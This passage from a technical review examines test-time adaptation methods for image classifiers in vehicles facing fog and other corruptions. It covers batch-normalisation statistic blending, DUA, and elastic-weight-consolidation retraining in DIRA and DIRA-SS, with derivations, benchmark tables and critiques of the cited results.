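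Schneider and colleagues checked whether shifted statistics really go with lost accuracy. For one channel, with source statistics $\mu_s,\sigma_s$ and target statistics $\mu_t,\sigma_t$, their squared distance is

$$\Big(1-\frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_s}\Big)^2+\frac{(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2}{\sigma_s^2},$$

which comes to 0.81 for the foggy channel above. Averaged over the layers of a ResNet-50, the distance correlated well with the error on each corruption, especially within a group such as noise or blur. It also predicted the error that remained after adaptation, so matching means and variances does not remove the whole problem. The shift was largest in certain early and late layers, those that reduce the resolution of the feature maps.

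When Nado and colleagues replaced the statistics in only the last batch normalisation layer of a small ResNet, the network did worse on CIFAR-10-C than with no change. By that layer, errors from all the earlier layers had accumulated.

### Mixing old and new statistics

A handful of frames gives a poor estimate of a mean and a worse one of a variance. Schneider and colleagues therefore blend the statistics $\mu_t,\sigma_t^2$ of $n$ target images with the stored source statistics, which keep a share $r$:

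$$r=\frac{N}{N+n},\qquad \bar\mu=r\,\mu_s+(1-r)\,\mu_t,\qquad \bar\sigma^2=r\,\sigma_s^2+(1-r)\,\sigma_t^2 .$$

The constant $N$ weights the source statistics as if the sample also contained $N$ source images. At $N=0$ the network uses only the target statistics, and as $N$ grows it approaches the unadapted network. With $N=16$ and $n=8$, the source statistics get a weight of 16/24, or two thirds, and the target statistics get one third.

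In the example channel, the blend gives a mean of 1.67 and a variance of 2.75. The cut-off is now 1.33 standard deviations above the foggy mean, so about 9% of the activations pass it, compared with 2% before adaptation and 50% with full replacement. A seemingly moderate blend can therefore leave most of a large shift uncorrected.

The reason to accept this is sampling error. Schneider and colleagues analyse the trade-off with a simple model that treats the images as independent samples and ignores the structure of the network. Under it, the expected squared error of the blended mean is

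$$\frac{N^2(\mu_s-\mu_t)^2+n\,\sigma_t^2}{(N+n)^2}.$$

The first term in the numerator is the error from relying on the wrong source mean, and the second is the error from having only $n$ images. Setting the derivative with respect to $N$ to zero gives $N=\sigma_t^2/(\mu_s-\mu_t)^2$ for any $n$. So $N=16$ is best for a channel whose mean has moved by a quarter of a standard deviation. The mean of the example channel has moved by two standard deviations, so its best $N$ is 0.25. The same $N$ is used for thousands of channels, so it will be wrong for many of them. Schneider and colleagues recommend a value between 8 and 128 when fewer than 32 images are available.

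Their results for a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, averaged over all 15 corruptions and five severities, are these:

| Images used for the new statistics | Mean corruption error | Top-1 accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 39.2 |
| 1 | 71.4 | not given |
| 8 | 65.0 | 48.6 |
| All 50,000 | 62.2 | 50.7 |

Adapting on eight images gives about four fifths of the improvement that adapting on 50,000 gives. Blending in the source statistics matters most when the network has seen few images. Without them ($N=0$), the network needed around eight images to match its unadapted score. The error had nearly levelled off after 16 to 32 images. The last row uses the whole test set before scoring any of it, which no vehicle could do, but this makes little difference to the conclusion because the error levels off so early.

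Replacing the statistics improved all 25 pretrained networks that Schneider and colleagues took from a standard software library, typically lowering mean corruption error by about 10 points. It also helped networks already trained on distorted images, lowering the AugMix network's error from 65.3 to 51.0. A ResNet-50 with group normalisation had an error of 72.4, which was lower than that of the unadapted network with batch normalisation but ten points higher than that of the adapted one. Schneider and colleagues suspect that networks without batch normalisation undergo the same internal shift, but that it is spread through their weights, where it is harder to correct.

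When the statistics come from the test batch, each prediction depends on the other images in that batch. The same image can therefore get different predictions, which is a problem for safety engineers. To avoid this, Nado and colleagues computed the statistics on the first batch of 500 images from each corruption, froze them, and used them for all later batches. Performance fell only marginally. The benefit evidently comes from using statistics that match the corruption, so a vehicle could compute them once in fog and reuse them for as long as the fog stays the same.

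### Where new statistics do harm

The gain grows with the severity of the corruption. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested a wide 28-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10-C in batches of 200. Mehrbod, Vianna and colleagues (2025), in *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration*, tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C in batches of 512, adding the four extra corruptions to the usual 15. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

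| Severity | CIFAR-10-C, unadapted | CIFAR-10-C, new statistics | ImageNet-C, unadapted | ImageNet-C, new statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9 | 90.4 | 61.9 | 67.7 |
| 3 | 74.9 | 86.5 | 41.6 | 53.1 |
| 5 | 56.5 | 79.6 | 19.4 | 32.9 |

Guha Majumdar and Saha found an average gain of 12.2 points over the 75 conditions, with gains of 25.9 points for noise, 14.4 for blur, 7.3 for the digital corruptions and 4.6 for weather. The gain was largest for noise, even though fog cancels in the algebra above and noise does not, probably because noise does far more damage to begin with. Under the heaviest impulse noise, new statistics raised their network's score from 27.1% to 63.7%, while under most weather corruptions there was much less to recover.

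The new statistics lowered accuracy in seven of the 75 conditions. All seven were mild: brightness at severities 1 to 3, fog at 1 and 2, and contrast and defocus blur at 1. The network was already about 90% accurate or better in these conditions. Its stored statistics, averaged over the whole training set, were still nearly right, and the software replaced them with an estimate from only 200 images. The loss was small, 0.8 points on the mildest brightness change, but it matters because a vehicle operates in conditions like these most of the time.

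Nado and colleagues saw a larger drop in accuracy on ImageNet-v2, a set of new photographs collected in the same way as the original ImageNet. A ResNet-50 fell from 62.0% to 58.3% when it used the statistics of each batch, yet its confidence became a better guide to its accuracy. On the same kind of data, Schneider and colleagues found that batch statistics performed as well as the stored ones only when the batches were large, and never better.

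Very small batches are even worse. Normalising over a single picture gives every channel a mean of zero, so the mean of a channel that responds to wheels no longer indicates whether the picture contains more wheel than most. *Bag of Tricks for Fully Test-Time Adaptation* (Mounsaveng, Chiaroni and colleagues, 2023) tested a ResNet-50 running Tent, which uses the same batch statistics and also adjusts the scale and shift parameters. Its accuracy on ImageNet-C was 5.5% with batches of two and 0.14% with single images, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Accuracy stayed steady in networks with group or layer normalisation. Blending in the source statistics is meant to prevent the loss of accuracy that small batches cause under batch normalisation.

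The method also relies on one correction fitting every image in the batch. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions and severities of ImageNet-C together, adaptation reduced the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. Noise and fog need different corrections, and an average of the two suits neither. Nado and colleagues still found some benefit with up to 19 corruptions mixed together, but they were measuring how well confidence matched accuracy. A similar problem arises when all the frames in a batch show the same few objects, because the layer then corrects for a change of scene as if it were a change of weather.

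Replacing means and variances does not correct every shift. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs chosen because standard classifiers misclassify them, the error of Schneider and colleagues' network stayed above 99%. They take the success on ImageNet-C as a sign that common corruptions preserve the features a classifier relies on and change only their scale, whereas the problem on ImageNet-A lies in the features themselves.

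### Large-scale pretraining and newer networks

The gain can also vanish because the network has too little left to correct. Schneider and colleagues tested versions of ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50, that had been trained first on 3.5 billion Instagram images and then on ImageNet. The scores are mean corruption errors.

| Network | Pretraining | Stored statistics | New statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
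| ResNeXt-101, 32x8d | None | 66.6 | 56.7 |
| ResNeXt-101, 32x8d | 3.5 billion images | 51.7 | 51.6 |
| ResNeXt-101, 32x48d | 3.5 billion images | 45.7 | 47.3 |

The first two rows compare the same architecture, so size cannot explain the difference. Pretraining eliminated a gain of 9.9 points, and in the largest network, replacing the statistics made performance worse. Nado and colleagues got a similar result with an EfficientNet pretrained on 300 million images. They suggest that such a large collection already contains many pictures resembling the corrupted ones, so the stored statistics would describe foggy images better than statistics computed from one batch. This is a reasonable guess. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) acts on the finding by adapting the statistics of every network it tests except the EfficientNet pretrained at this scale.

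Many current networks store no batch statistics, so the experiment cannot be repeated on them directly. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, use layer normalisation, as do several recent convolutional networks. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) uses a ResNet-50 with group normalisation and a vision transformer with layer normalisation for its ImageNet-C experiments, and only its small CIFAR networks still have batch normalisation.

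These newer networks are also more accurate before adaptation. Khazem and Mohamed Serouis (2026), in *Adapting Without Gradients*, compared two ResNets with four networks that use layer normalisation. On CIFAR-10-C, the ResNets averaged 72.0% accuracy without adaptation and 85.7% with Tent, while the layer-normalised networks averaged 86.7% without adaptation. On CIFAR-100-C, the corresponding figures were 48.4%, 62.9% and 65.1%. The groups differ in much more than their normalisation layers, so this is weak evidence about which kind of layer is better. But an engineer choosing a classifier today may gain as much accuracy from using a newer network as from adapting an older one.

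The underlying idea, moving activations back to where the network expects them, does carry over. Mehrbod and colleagues store 101 percentiles of each channel's activations, measured on 10,000 training images. In use, they compute the same percentiles on the incoming batch. An activation $x$ that falls between the batch's percentiles $p^T_j$ and $p^T_{j+1}$ moves to the corresponding place between the source percentiles $p^S_j$ and $p^S_{j+1}$:

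$$x\;\mapsto\;p^S_j+\frac{x-p^T_j}{p^T_{j+1}-p^T_j}\,\big(p^S_{j+1}-p^S_j\big).$$

This method works after any kind of normalisation layer. In theory it undoes any corruption that applies an increasing function to each activation, whereas replacing the mean and variance undoes only a shift and a rescaling. Random noise is not a function of the activation, so neither method can undo it exactly.

On a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k (about 14 million images), matching percentiles in batches of 512 raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 60.0% to 63.8% at severity 3 and from 40.6% to 45.9% at severity 5. A transformer trained only on the 1,000-class ImageNet gained 3.0 and 4.3 points at the same severities. Moderate pretraining therefore did not remove the benefit. But ImageNet-21k is less than a hundredth the size of the Instagram collection, so this result doesn't refute the one from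 2020. On the ResNet-50 with batch normalisation, matching percentiles gave 54.4% accuracy at severity 3, compared with 53.1% for replacing only the means and variances, which suggests that replacing those two statistics already achieves most of what this kind of correction can.

Khazem and Mohamed Serouis instead work on the features that enter the final layer. They store the mean and covariance of each class, then shift and rescale all the classes together to match the incoming batch. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10-C, this raised accuracy from 71.5% to 86.2% with no change to the network. On ImageNet-C it lowered accuracy by 21.2 points. Their batches held 64 images, so at least 936 of the 1,000 classes were missing from each one, and the batch's statistics depended as much on which classes were present as on the corruption. Their software includes a check for this situation, which rejected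 every ImageNet-C batch and fell back on the unadapted classifier.

### DUA: one image at a time

A vehicle entering fog does not receive 64 varied images at once, but it could keep a running average of the normalisation statistics. Schneider and colleagues report that an average updated from single images works almost as well as statistics from the full dataset. MixNorm, as Maharana and colleagues describe it, estimates statistics for each image separately and refines them with an average over earlier images. The weight given to each new image is hard to choose, because too much makes the statistics unstable and too little makes them slow to reflect a change in the weather.

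Mirza, Micorek and colleagues (2021), in *The Norm Must Go On*, deal with this by starting fast and slowing down. Their method, Dynamic Unsupervised Adaptation (DUA), begins from the source statistics. For each incoming image it makes 64 copies with random crops, mirrorings and quarter turns, passes them through the network, and records the mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$ of each channel. It then updates the running values:

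$$\hat\mu_k=(1-m_k)\,\hat\mu_{k-1}+m_k\,\mu_k,\qquad \hat\sigma_k^2=(1-m_k)\,\hat\sigma_{k-1}^2+m_k\,\sigma_k^2,$$

$$m_k=0.1\times0.94^{k}+0.005 .$$

The weight $m_k$, which the paper calls momentum, is 9.9% for the first image, 2.6% for the 25th and 0.5% for the 100th. The constant 0.005 keeps the weight from reaching zero. The copies make the estimates steadier, and eight work almost as well as 64.

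Each update multiplies the remaining share of the source statistics by $1-m_k$. After 100 images that share is

$$\prod_{k=1}^{100}(1-m_k)\approx 0.12 ,$$

so 12% of each stored mean and variance still comes from clean training images. The same calculation gives the other shares in this table. The errors are for a 26-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, averaged over the 15 corruptions and 300 random orderings of the test images.

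| Images seen | Share of source statistics left | Error, % |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 49.2 |
| 5 | 63% | 36.4 |
| 25 | 25% | 28.3 |
| 100 | 12% | 27.2 |

More than half of the improvement comes from the first five images, while the statistics are still mostly those of the source domain, and 95% comes within the first 25. Mirza and colleagues conclude that the order of the images does not matter, because the standard deviation over the 300 orderings never exceeded 0.4 points. That conclusion holds for random orders but may not hold for consecutive frames from one street.

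In their main comparison, DUA used 80 images per corruption and reached an error of 26.8%. TTT reached 31.4% and NORM 32.9%, both with access to the whole test set. At severity 1, NORM raised the error from 16.8% to 19.7%, while DUA lowered it to 13.6%. Keeping some of the source statistics probably helps when the shift is mild, but this comparison may overstate DUA's advantage. Guha Majumdar and Saha found that new statistics alone improved average accuracy at severity 1 by 3.5 points on a different network, so NORM may have been unusually weak here. DUA also uses augmented copies, unlike NORM, and the comparison does not separate their effect from that of keeping source statistics.

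### Detecting cars in fog

Mirza and colleagues also tested DUA on object detection, a task that a vehicle faces. They trained YOLOv3, a network that draws boxes around objects, on the KITTI driving dataset, then adapted it with 25 images from a version of KITTI with fog rendered onto the photographs. The figures are mean average precision in the thickest fog, with 30 metres of visibility. This score is higher when the network finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms.

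| Detector | Cars | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 30.9 | 34.1 | 16.2 |
| DUA | 51.4 | 48.5 | 33.1 |
| Trained with labels for the foggy images | 71.3 | 64.5 | 63.2 |

The average gain from these figures is 17.3 points, though the paper's text gives 17.7. DUA closes about half of the gap to the fully trained detector for cars and pedestrians, and about a third of it for cyclists. In the heaviest simulated rain, it gains 7.1 points on average.

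Both kinds of weather were artificial. When Mirza and colleagues adapted a detector from real daytime scenes to real night-time ones, its score for cars rose only from 75.3 to 77.2, whereas training with labels would have raised it to 86.9. The gains for pedestrians and cyclists were similarly small. Rendered fog suits the method because it fades every scene in much the same way, whereas darkness changes what is visible, with headlights, glare and large areas where the camera records almost nothing.

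### When the fog clears

To test forgetting, Mirza and colleagues adapted the detector to fog, then to clear daytime images, and repeated the cycle. Performance on clear images dropped slightly (at iteration 100 it was 5.8% below the daytime baseline) and quickly recovered. They attribute this to the fixed weights. This is one of the few tests that return an adapted network to its source domain, and the result is encouraging, though it covers only one detector and one kind of artificial weather.

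Their explanation is sound, because DUA never changes the weights, which hold everything the network learned about cars and cyclists. It updates only two numbers per channel, the running mean and variance. A ResNet-50 has about 53,000 of these numbers, compared with 25.6 million learned parameters, so a copy of the originals takes up roughly 200 kilobytes. Reloading that copy restores the source model exactly. Even without it, the statistics drift back towards their old values once the images are clear again, because the rest of the network has not changed.

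A network that computes new normalisation statistics for every batch carries nothing over from earlier batches, so it can't forget. Guha Majumdar and Saha tested one on 256 batches of changing corruptions. It scored 72.46% on Gaussian noise the first time, and the same after 160 batches of other corruptions. The design guarantees equal scores, provided the images are comparable.

Stored statistics can still be wrong for the images that come next. If the example channel has a stored mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 after adapting to fog, clear images will push 69% of its normalised activations above zero, instead of the half seen in training, and their spread will be four times too large. This is source forgetting, even though no weights have changed. Schneider and colleagues observed the effect in a whole network. They gave a ResNet-50 the statistics of one corruption after another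 and tested it on clean images, and its error rose with the distance between those statistics and the original ones.

How long the fog's effect on the statistics lasts depends on the momentum. By the 100th foggy frame, DUA's momentum has almost reached its minimum, and the published formula never raises it again. When each new image contributes 0.5% of the statistics, the fog's share takes 138 clear frames to halve and about 460 to fall to a tenth of its initial value, or 14 and 46 seconds at ten frames per second. Resetting the momentum to its starting value would shorten the recovery to a few frames, and reloading the saved statistics would make it immediate, but the software would first have to detect that the fog had gone.

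## Retraining on a few labelled images with elastic weight consolidation (DIRA)

DUA does not change any learned weights, which limits both what it can correct and what it can forget. DIRA (Dynamic Incremental Regularised Adaptation) retrains the weights. Ghobrial and colleagues designed it for 2 to 100 images from the new domain, each labelled with its correct class. DIRA guards against overfitting to so few images with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to important weights. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues devised EWC in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) so that one network could learn several tasks in sequence.

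### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

Suppose a network has learned from source data $D_s$ and now receives labelled target data $D_t$. EWC treats the weights $\theta$ as an unknown quantity, some values of which are more probable than others given the data. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\log p(\theta\mid D_s,D_t)=\log p(D_t\mid\theta)+\log p(\theta\mid D_s)-\log p(D_t\mid D_s).$$

The first term on the right is $-L_t(\theta)$, where $L_t$ is the ordinary training loss on the target images. The last term does not contain $\theta$, so it does not affect which weights are best. The source data enter only through the middle term, the posterior probability of the weights given $D_s$. A vehicle that stored this function would not need its training images, but a function of millions of variables is far too complicated to store.

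EWC stores a quadratic approximation instead. Let $\theta_s$ be the source weights and $f(\theta)=-\log p(\theta\mid D_s)$. Training has brought $f$ to a minimum at $\theta_s$, so the slope there is zero and the first term of the Taylor series that varies is the second-order one:

$$f(\theta)\approx f(\theta_s)+\tfrac12(\theta-\theta_s)^{\top}H(\theta-\theta_s).$$

The Hessian $H$ holds one second derivative for every pair of weights, or about 650 trillion numbers for the 25.6 million parameters of a ResNet-50. EWC keeps only the diagonal, one number per weight. The diagonal leaves out how a change in one weight can offset a change in another.

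Even the diagonal would be awkward to compute directly, so EWC estimates it from first derivatives. Let $p$ be the probability that the network gives to class $y$ for an image $x$. These probabilities sum to one whatever the weights are, so the first and second derivatives of the sum are both zero. In terms of $\log p$,

$$\sum_y p\,\frac{\partial\log p}{\partial\theta_j}=0,\qquad \sum_y p\left[\frac{\partial^2\log p}{\partial\theta_j^2}+\Big(\frac{\partial\log p}{\partial\theta_j}\Big)^2\right]=0.$$

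The second equation shows that the average curvature of $-\log p$ equals the average squared slope of $\log p$, an identity that Aich (2021), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC)*, also uses to explain the method. Averaging the squared slope over $N$ source images gives the Fisher information of weight $j$:

$$F_j=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_y p(y\mid x_i,\theta_s)\left(\frac{\partial\log p(y\mid x_i,\theta)}{\partial\theta_j}\bigg|_{\theta=\theta_s}\right)^{2}.$$

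$F_j$ is large when a small change in the weight would noticeably alter the network's predictions on clean images. It is never negative, so moving a weight away from its old value never lowers the penalty.

In *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, Huszár (2017) writes the curvature as $N$ times the Fisher information, plus a term for whatever was assumed about the weights before training. EWC drops the extra term and replaces $N$ with an adjustable strength $\lambda$. The network then minimises

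$$L(\theta)=L_t(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j F_j(\theta_j-\theta_{s,j})^2 .$$

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to springs that tie each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs for more important weights.

A toy network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows why the stiffness should vary between weights. Both weights start at zero. The source loss is $\tfrac12(100a^2+0.01b^2)$, so changing $a$ raises it far more than an equal change in $b$. The target loss is $\tfrac12(a+b-1)^2$, which changing either weight alone could reduce to zero.

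| Penalty | $a$ | $b$ | Source loss | Target loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Stiffness 50 on both weights | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.018 | 0.46 |
| EWC, stiffness 100 and 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.00005 |

EWC adapts the model to the new task almost entirely by changing the unimportant weight. With the uniform penalty, the model barely learns the new task, yet its performance on the old one still falls more than with EWC.

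Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern in a network trained to classify handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled in a different fixed order for each task. With plain gradient descent, the network forgot the first task while learning the second. A uniform penalty preserved the first task much better but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. With EWC, the network learned the second task and retained the first. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) also found much less forgetting with EWC, but slightly slower learning on new tasks. These experiments used a full training set for every task, so they do not show that EWC can prevent overfitting to ten images.

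### Two assumptions behind the approximation

The derivation assumes that training has reached an optimum. Otherwise the slope at $\theta_s$ is not zero, and the quadratic leaves out a first-order term. It also assumes enough source images to estimate $F_j$ reliably. A manufacturer can meet both conditions before deployment, but a vehicle with only a few dozen foggy frames can't get a reliable Fisher estimate for fog.

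The first assumption can also undermine the estimate in practice. Many programs use the "empirical" Fisher, which replaces the sum over all classes with the squared slope for the correct class alone. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 99%, the squared slope with respect to that class's score is $0.01^2=0.0001$, compared with 0.16 at a probability of 60%. The exact calculation gives 0.0099 and 0.24. The uncertain image therefore counts 1,600 times as much as the confidently classified one in the empirical version, but about 24 times as much in the exact version.

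Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, argues that this is a flaw, because later training can still make a network forget images it now classifies easily. He divides out the size of each image's gradient at the network's output. On ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic renditions, this raised accuracy by 2.0 points over ordinary EWC. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) instead reverses the sign of the network's class scores while computing importance, which keeps the gradients large on confident predictions. Both methods were tested on learning a sequence of tasks, so their value for adapting to a few corrupted images is unknown.

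### What happens with a third domain

For a network that has learned tasks A and B and must now learn task C, Kirkpatrick and colleagues suggest keeping two penalties, one centred on the weights learned for A and one on those learned for B. Huszár shows that this counts A twice, because the network learned B with the penalty for A in place, so the weights learned for B are already a compromise between the two tasks.

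Suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$ and learns tasks A, B and C in turn, with losses $\tfrac12\theta^2$, $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$ and $\tfrac12(\theta-2)^2$. Training on all three together would give $\theta=1$. Training on A gives 0, and then training on B with a penalty centred on 0 gives 0.5. Adding C with separate penalties centred on 0 and 0.5 gives 0.83, which is too close to A's optimum. Huszár's correction keeps a single penalty, centred on the latest value of 0.5, and adds the two importance values together, which gives exactly 1, as joint training does.

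DIRA avoids this problem by starting each retraining from the source model, not from a previously adapted one, and using a single penalty centred on the source weights.

### How DIRA adapts

DIRA grew out of experiments on handwritten digits. In *Operational Adaptation of DNN Classifiers using Elastic Weight Consolidation*, Ghobrial, Zheng and colleagues (2022) retrained a digit classifier ten times in a row, adding newly misclassified noisy digits each time. They compared gradient descent with and without EWC and tuned the learning rate for both. The tuning score penalised any setting that lowered accuracy on an original digit below a chosen threshold of 90%, 95% or 98%. Plain gradient descent still caused a great deal of forgetting, and EWC reduced it. Unlike the later tests on corrupted photographs, this experiment measured accuracy on the original images. It is therefore direct evidence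 that EWC reduces source forgetting, though on a very easy dataset.

Before deployment, engineers using DIRA train the classifier on clean images, compute the Fisher information for every weight from the training set, and store the trained weights and Fisher values on the vehicle. EWC needs only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix described in the papers. The vehicle therefore holds three numbers for every parameter: its original trained value, its Fisher value, and its current value.

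When the domain changes, the vehicle collects a few images with their correct classes. It loads the source model and retrains it by gradient descent, passing over the images ten times. Ghobrial and colleagues try every combination of five penalty strengths, from 0.25 to 2, and four learning rates, from 0.00001 to 0.01. They keep the combination with the highest Controlled Adaptation Score,

$$\mathrm{CAS}=A_T+10A_0,$$

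where $A_T$ is accuracy on the adaptation images and $A_0$ is accuracy on a clean test set. Suppose one setting reaches 70% on the foggy images and 94% on clean ones, while another reaches 85% and 92%. Their scores are 1,010 and 1,005, so DIRA chooses the first, even though it is 15 points worse on the foggy images. This weighting makes sense because $A_T$ comes from the same pictures the network has just trained on, so a high value may only mean that it has memorised them.

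Using the score to choose settings on the road requires a labelled set of clean images, even though the stored Fisher values mean the vehicle doesn't have to carry its training set. Fixing the settings beforehand avoids this requirement. In *DIRA-SS*, Ghobrial and Eder (2023) report that a learning rate of 0.00001 and a penalty strength of 1 were close to the best for DIRA, and they keep those values for a version that needs no labels.

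Labels are the harder requirement to meet. Ghobrial and colleagues assume that an outside source supplies them, but a vehicle that could correctly label its first foggy frames itself would have little need for a better classifier. DIRA is therefore more useful as a test of how much a network can learn from a few labelled images than as a method for cars on the road.

### What restores accuracy on clean images

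As with DUA's saved statistics, reloading the stored copy restores the source model, and it would do so even without the penalty. The penalty only limits how far each weight moves, and no finite strength guarantees that the adapted network will classify clean images as well as before. Ghobrial and Eder say that DIRA-SS ignores any loss of accuracy on earlier domains. The penalty is meant to help the network learn the current domain from few images by keeping knowledge from the source domain that is still useful in fog.

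The copy helps only if the vehicle has a way to detect when to load it. DIRA does not detect new domains. Ghobrial and colleagues leave that to other methods, and cite earlier work that measures how much incoming images differ from the training set. A false alarm would make the vehicle discard a useful adaptation and find new labelled images.

Ghobrial and colleagues also ran DIRA through four CIFAR-10-C corruptions one after another. Accuracy jumped as soon as images from each new corruption arrived, then kept rising. The test is episodic, although it looks like a continuous stream, so the order of the corruptions should hardly matter.

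### Results with 100 images

Ghobrial and Eder report that DIRA, using 100 labelled images per corruption, raised the mean accuracy of a ResNet-26 at severity 5 from 59.6% to 74.5% on CIFAR-10-C and from 31.4% to 45.8% on CIFAR-100-C. On CIFAR-10-C, the adapted network scored 84.2% under brightness changes but only 60.2% under reduced contrast.

In an earlier CIFAR-100-C table by Ghobrial and colleagues, the source accuracy is lower, at 26.8%, and the method raises it to 43.8%. The gains are uneven. Accuracy under Gaussian noise rose from 10.5% to 42.0%, while accuracy under brightness changes fell from 57.1% to 55.3%. As with new normalisation statistics, the method helps most where the corruption does the most damage, and it can slightly lower accuracy where the damage is small.

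To see which layers DIRA changes, Ghobrial and Eder adapted a ResNet-18 to different corruptions, using up to 100 images for each, and measured how much the weights varied between the adapted networks. The weights varied most in the layers near the input, especially in two of them. This is plausible, since the corruption alters the pixels while the classes stay the same. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had found something similar with scrambled digits, where two tasks with very different pixel orders relied on different weights in the early layers but shared weights in the later ones.

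### How much the penalty contributes

The most informative test compares DIRA with plain gradient descent on the same labelled images. Ghobrial and colleagues plot mean accuracy over 20 CIFAR-10-C corruptions against the number of images. With a learning rate of 0.01, which is common for full training, plain gradient descent is unstable and can fail badly. With a low rate, its accuracy rises steadily and eventually matches DIRA's. DIRA's advantage is mostly limited to fewer than about ten images, and even one image improves its accuracy.

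Much of the protection against overfitting therefore comes from taking small steps. Even DIRA's advantage with fewer than ten images may not be entirely due to the penalty, because DIRA chose its learning rate by search while plain gradient descent used a fixed one. With one image and ten passes, the network takes only ten steps, so its weights barely move at a very low rate, and a search can pick a higher one. A fairer comparison would run the same search with the penalty strength set to zero, since DIRA's five options for the penalty strength don't include zero.

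Batch normalisation may also contribute to DIRA's improvement. When a ResNet retrains in the usual way, its normalisation layers update their stored means and variances unless the software freezes them. Mirza and colleagues' results with DUA show that updating these statistics alone can bring large gains with as few as five images. Plain gradient descent would benefit in the same way, so comparing it with DIRA cannot show how much of DIRA's improvement comes from changes to the weights.

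### The pull on a single weight

We can estimate roughly when the penalty can matter from its gradient. Ghobrial and colleagues write the penalty without the factor of one half, as $\lambda\sum_j F_j(\theta_j-\theta_{s,j})^2$. For a weight that has moved by $\delta$, the gradient is $2\lambda F\delta$, so one step at learning rate $\eta$ removes a fraction $2\eta\lambda F$ of the movement. *Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios* (2018) likens EWC to weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks weights towards zero, except that EWC shrinks them towards their old values.

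This example uses $\delta=0.0001$, $\lambda=1$ and $\eta=0.00001$. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the Fisher information summed over them is 50,000 times the average.

| Fisher information | Value of $F$ | Gradient of the penalty | Share of the movement removed per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, averaged | 0.0001 | 0.00000002 | 0.0000002% |
| Large, averaged | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.002% |
| Small, summed | 5 | 0.001 | 0.01% |
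| Large, summed | 50,000 | 10 | 100% |

For comparison, a steady target-loss gradient of 0.1 would move a weight by 0.0001 in 100 steps. With averaged Fisher values, the penalty's pull on even a weight with the large value is 500 times weaker than that gradient, so it has almost no effect over a short retraining. With summed values, the pull is 100 times stronger than the gradient and effectively holds the weight in place, while unimportant weights remain free to move.

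The formula in the DIRA paper sums over the source images, which would make the penalty effective, but programs often differ from the formulas they implement. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compares five ways of computing the Fisher information. A common shortcut combines the gradients of a whole batch before squaring them, so gradients of opposite sign cancel. On a digit benchmark, this shortcut needed a penalty strength orders of magnitude larger than the exact calculation did. On a harder benchmark that splits CIFAR-10 into five tasks, the exact calculation reached 84.9% accuracy at its best setting, the shortcut 83.4%, and training without a penalty 69.5%. Van de Ven advises researchers to state how they compute the Fisher information and not to copy penalty strengths from other papers.

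Bayes' rule also implies that the penalty should weaken as target images accumulate. If $L_t$ is an average over $n$ target images and $F$ is an average over $N$ source images, the factor in front of DIRA's sum should be $N/(2n)$. With 50,000 source images, that is 25,000 for one target image and 250 for a hundred. This agrees with the finding that the penalty helps mainly when there are very few target images. But DIRA's five penalty strengths span only a factor of eight, so they cannot match this hundredfold change.

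### A reversed sign in the update rule

The update rule printed in both DIRA papers does not match the objective. Minimising the sum of the target loss and the penalty means subtracting both gradients, but the printed rule amounts to

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\left(\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial\theta}-\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\sum_j\lambda F_j(\theta_j-\theta_{s,j})^2\right).$$

The second minus sign makes the penalty push the weights away from their source values. For the large summed Fisher value in the table, the penalty term alone would double the weight's displacement at every step, taking it from 0.0001 to about 0.1 in ten steps. With averaged Fisher values the error would be hard to notice, because the displacement would grow by only 0.002% per step.

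This is probably a misprint. The objective has the correct sign, and programs usually compute the gradient from it automatically. Also, if the important weights doubled their distance from their source values at every step, the network would be unlikely to gain 15 points of accuracy. Anyone reimplementing DIRA can avoid the error by starting from the objective and checking that raising $\lambda$ keeps the weights closer to the source model.

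## Retraining on a few unlabelled images (DIRA-SS)

DIRA needs the correct class of every image it retrains on, but a vehicle driving in fog has no one to label its images. DIRA-SS, the self-supervised version, needs no labels. As in test-time training (TTT), the software rotates the foggy frames by known angles and retrains part of the network to predict the angle, while DIRA's elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalty keeps the important weights near their source values.

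Ghobrial and Eder proposed DIRA-SS in November 2023 in *On Self-Supervised Dynamic Incremental Regularised Adaptation*, which also gives an overview of DIRA. They revised the text that December. The DIRA-SS results below come from a later revision, which added the full experiments.

### Adding a rotation branch to a trained classifier

The method starts from a classifier trained only to name objects. Engineers split it at a chosen point. The layers before that point, with weights $\theta_e$, become the shared layers, and the layers after it remain the classification branch. The engineers then copy the later layers into a second branch, with weights $\theta_r$, and give the copy new outputs for the rotation angles.

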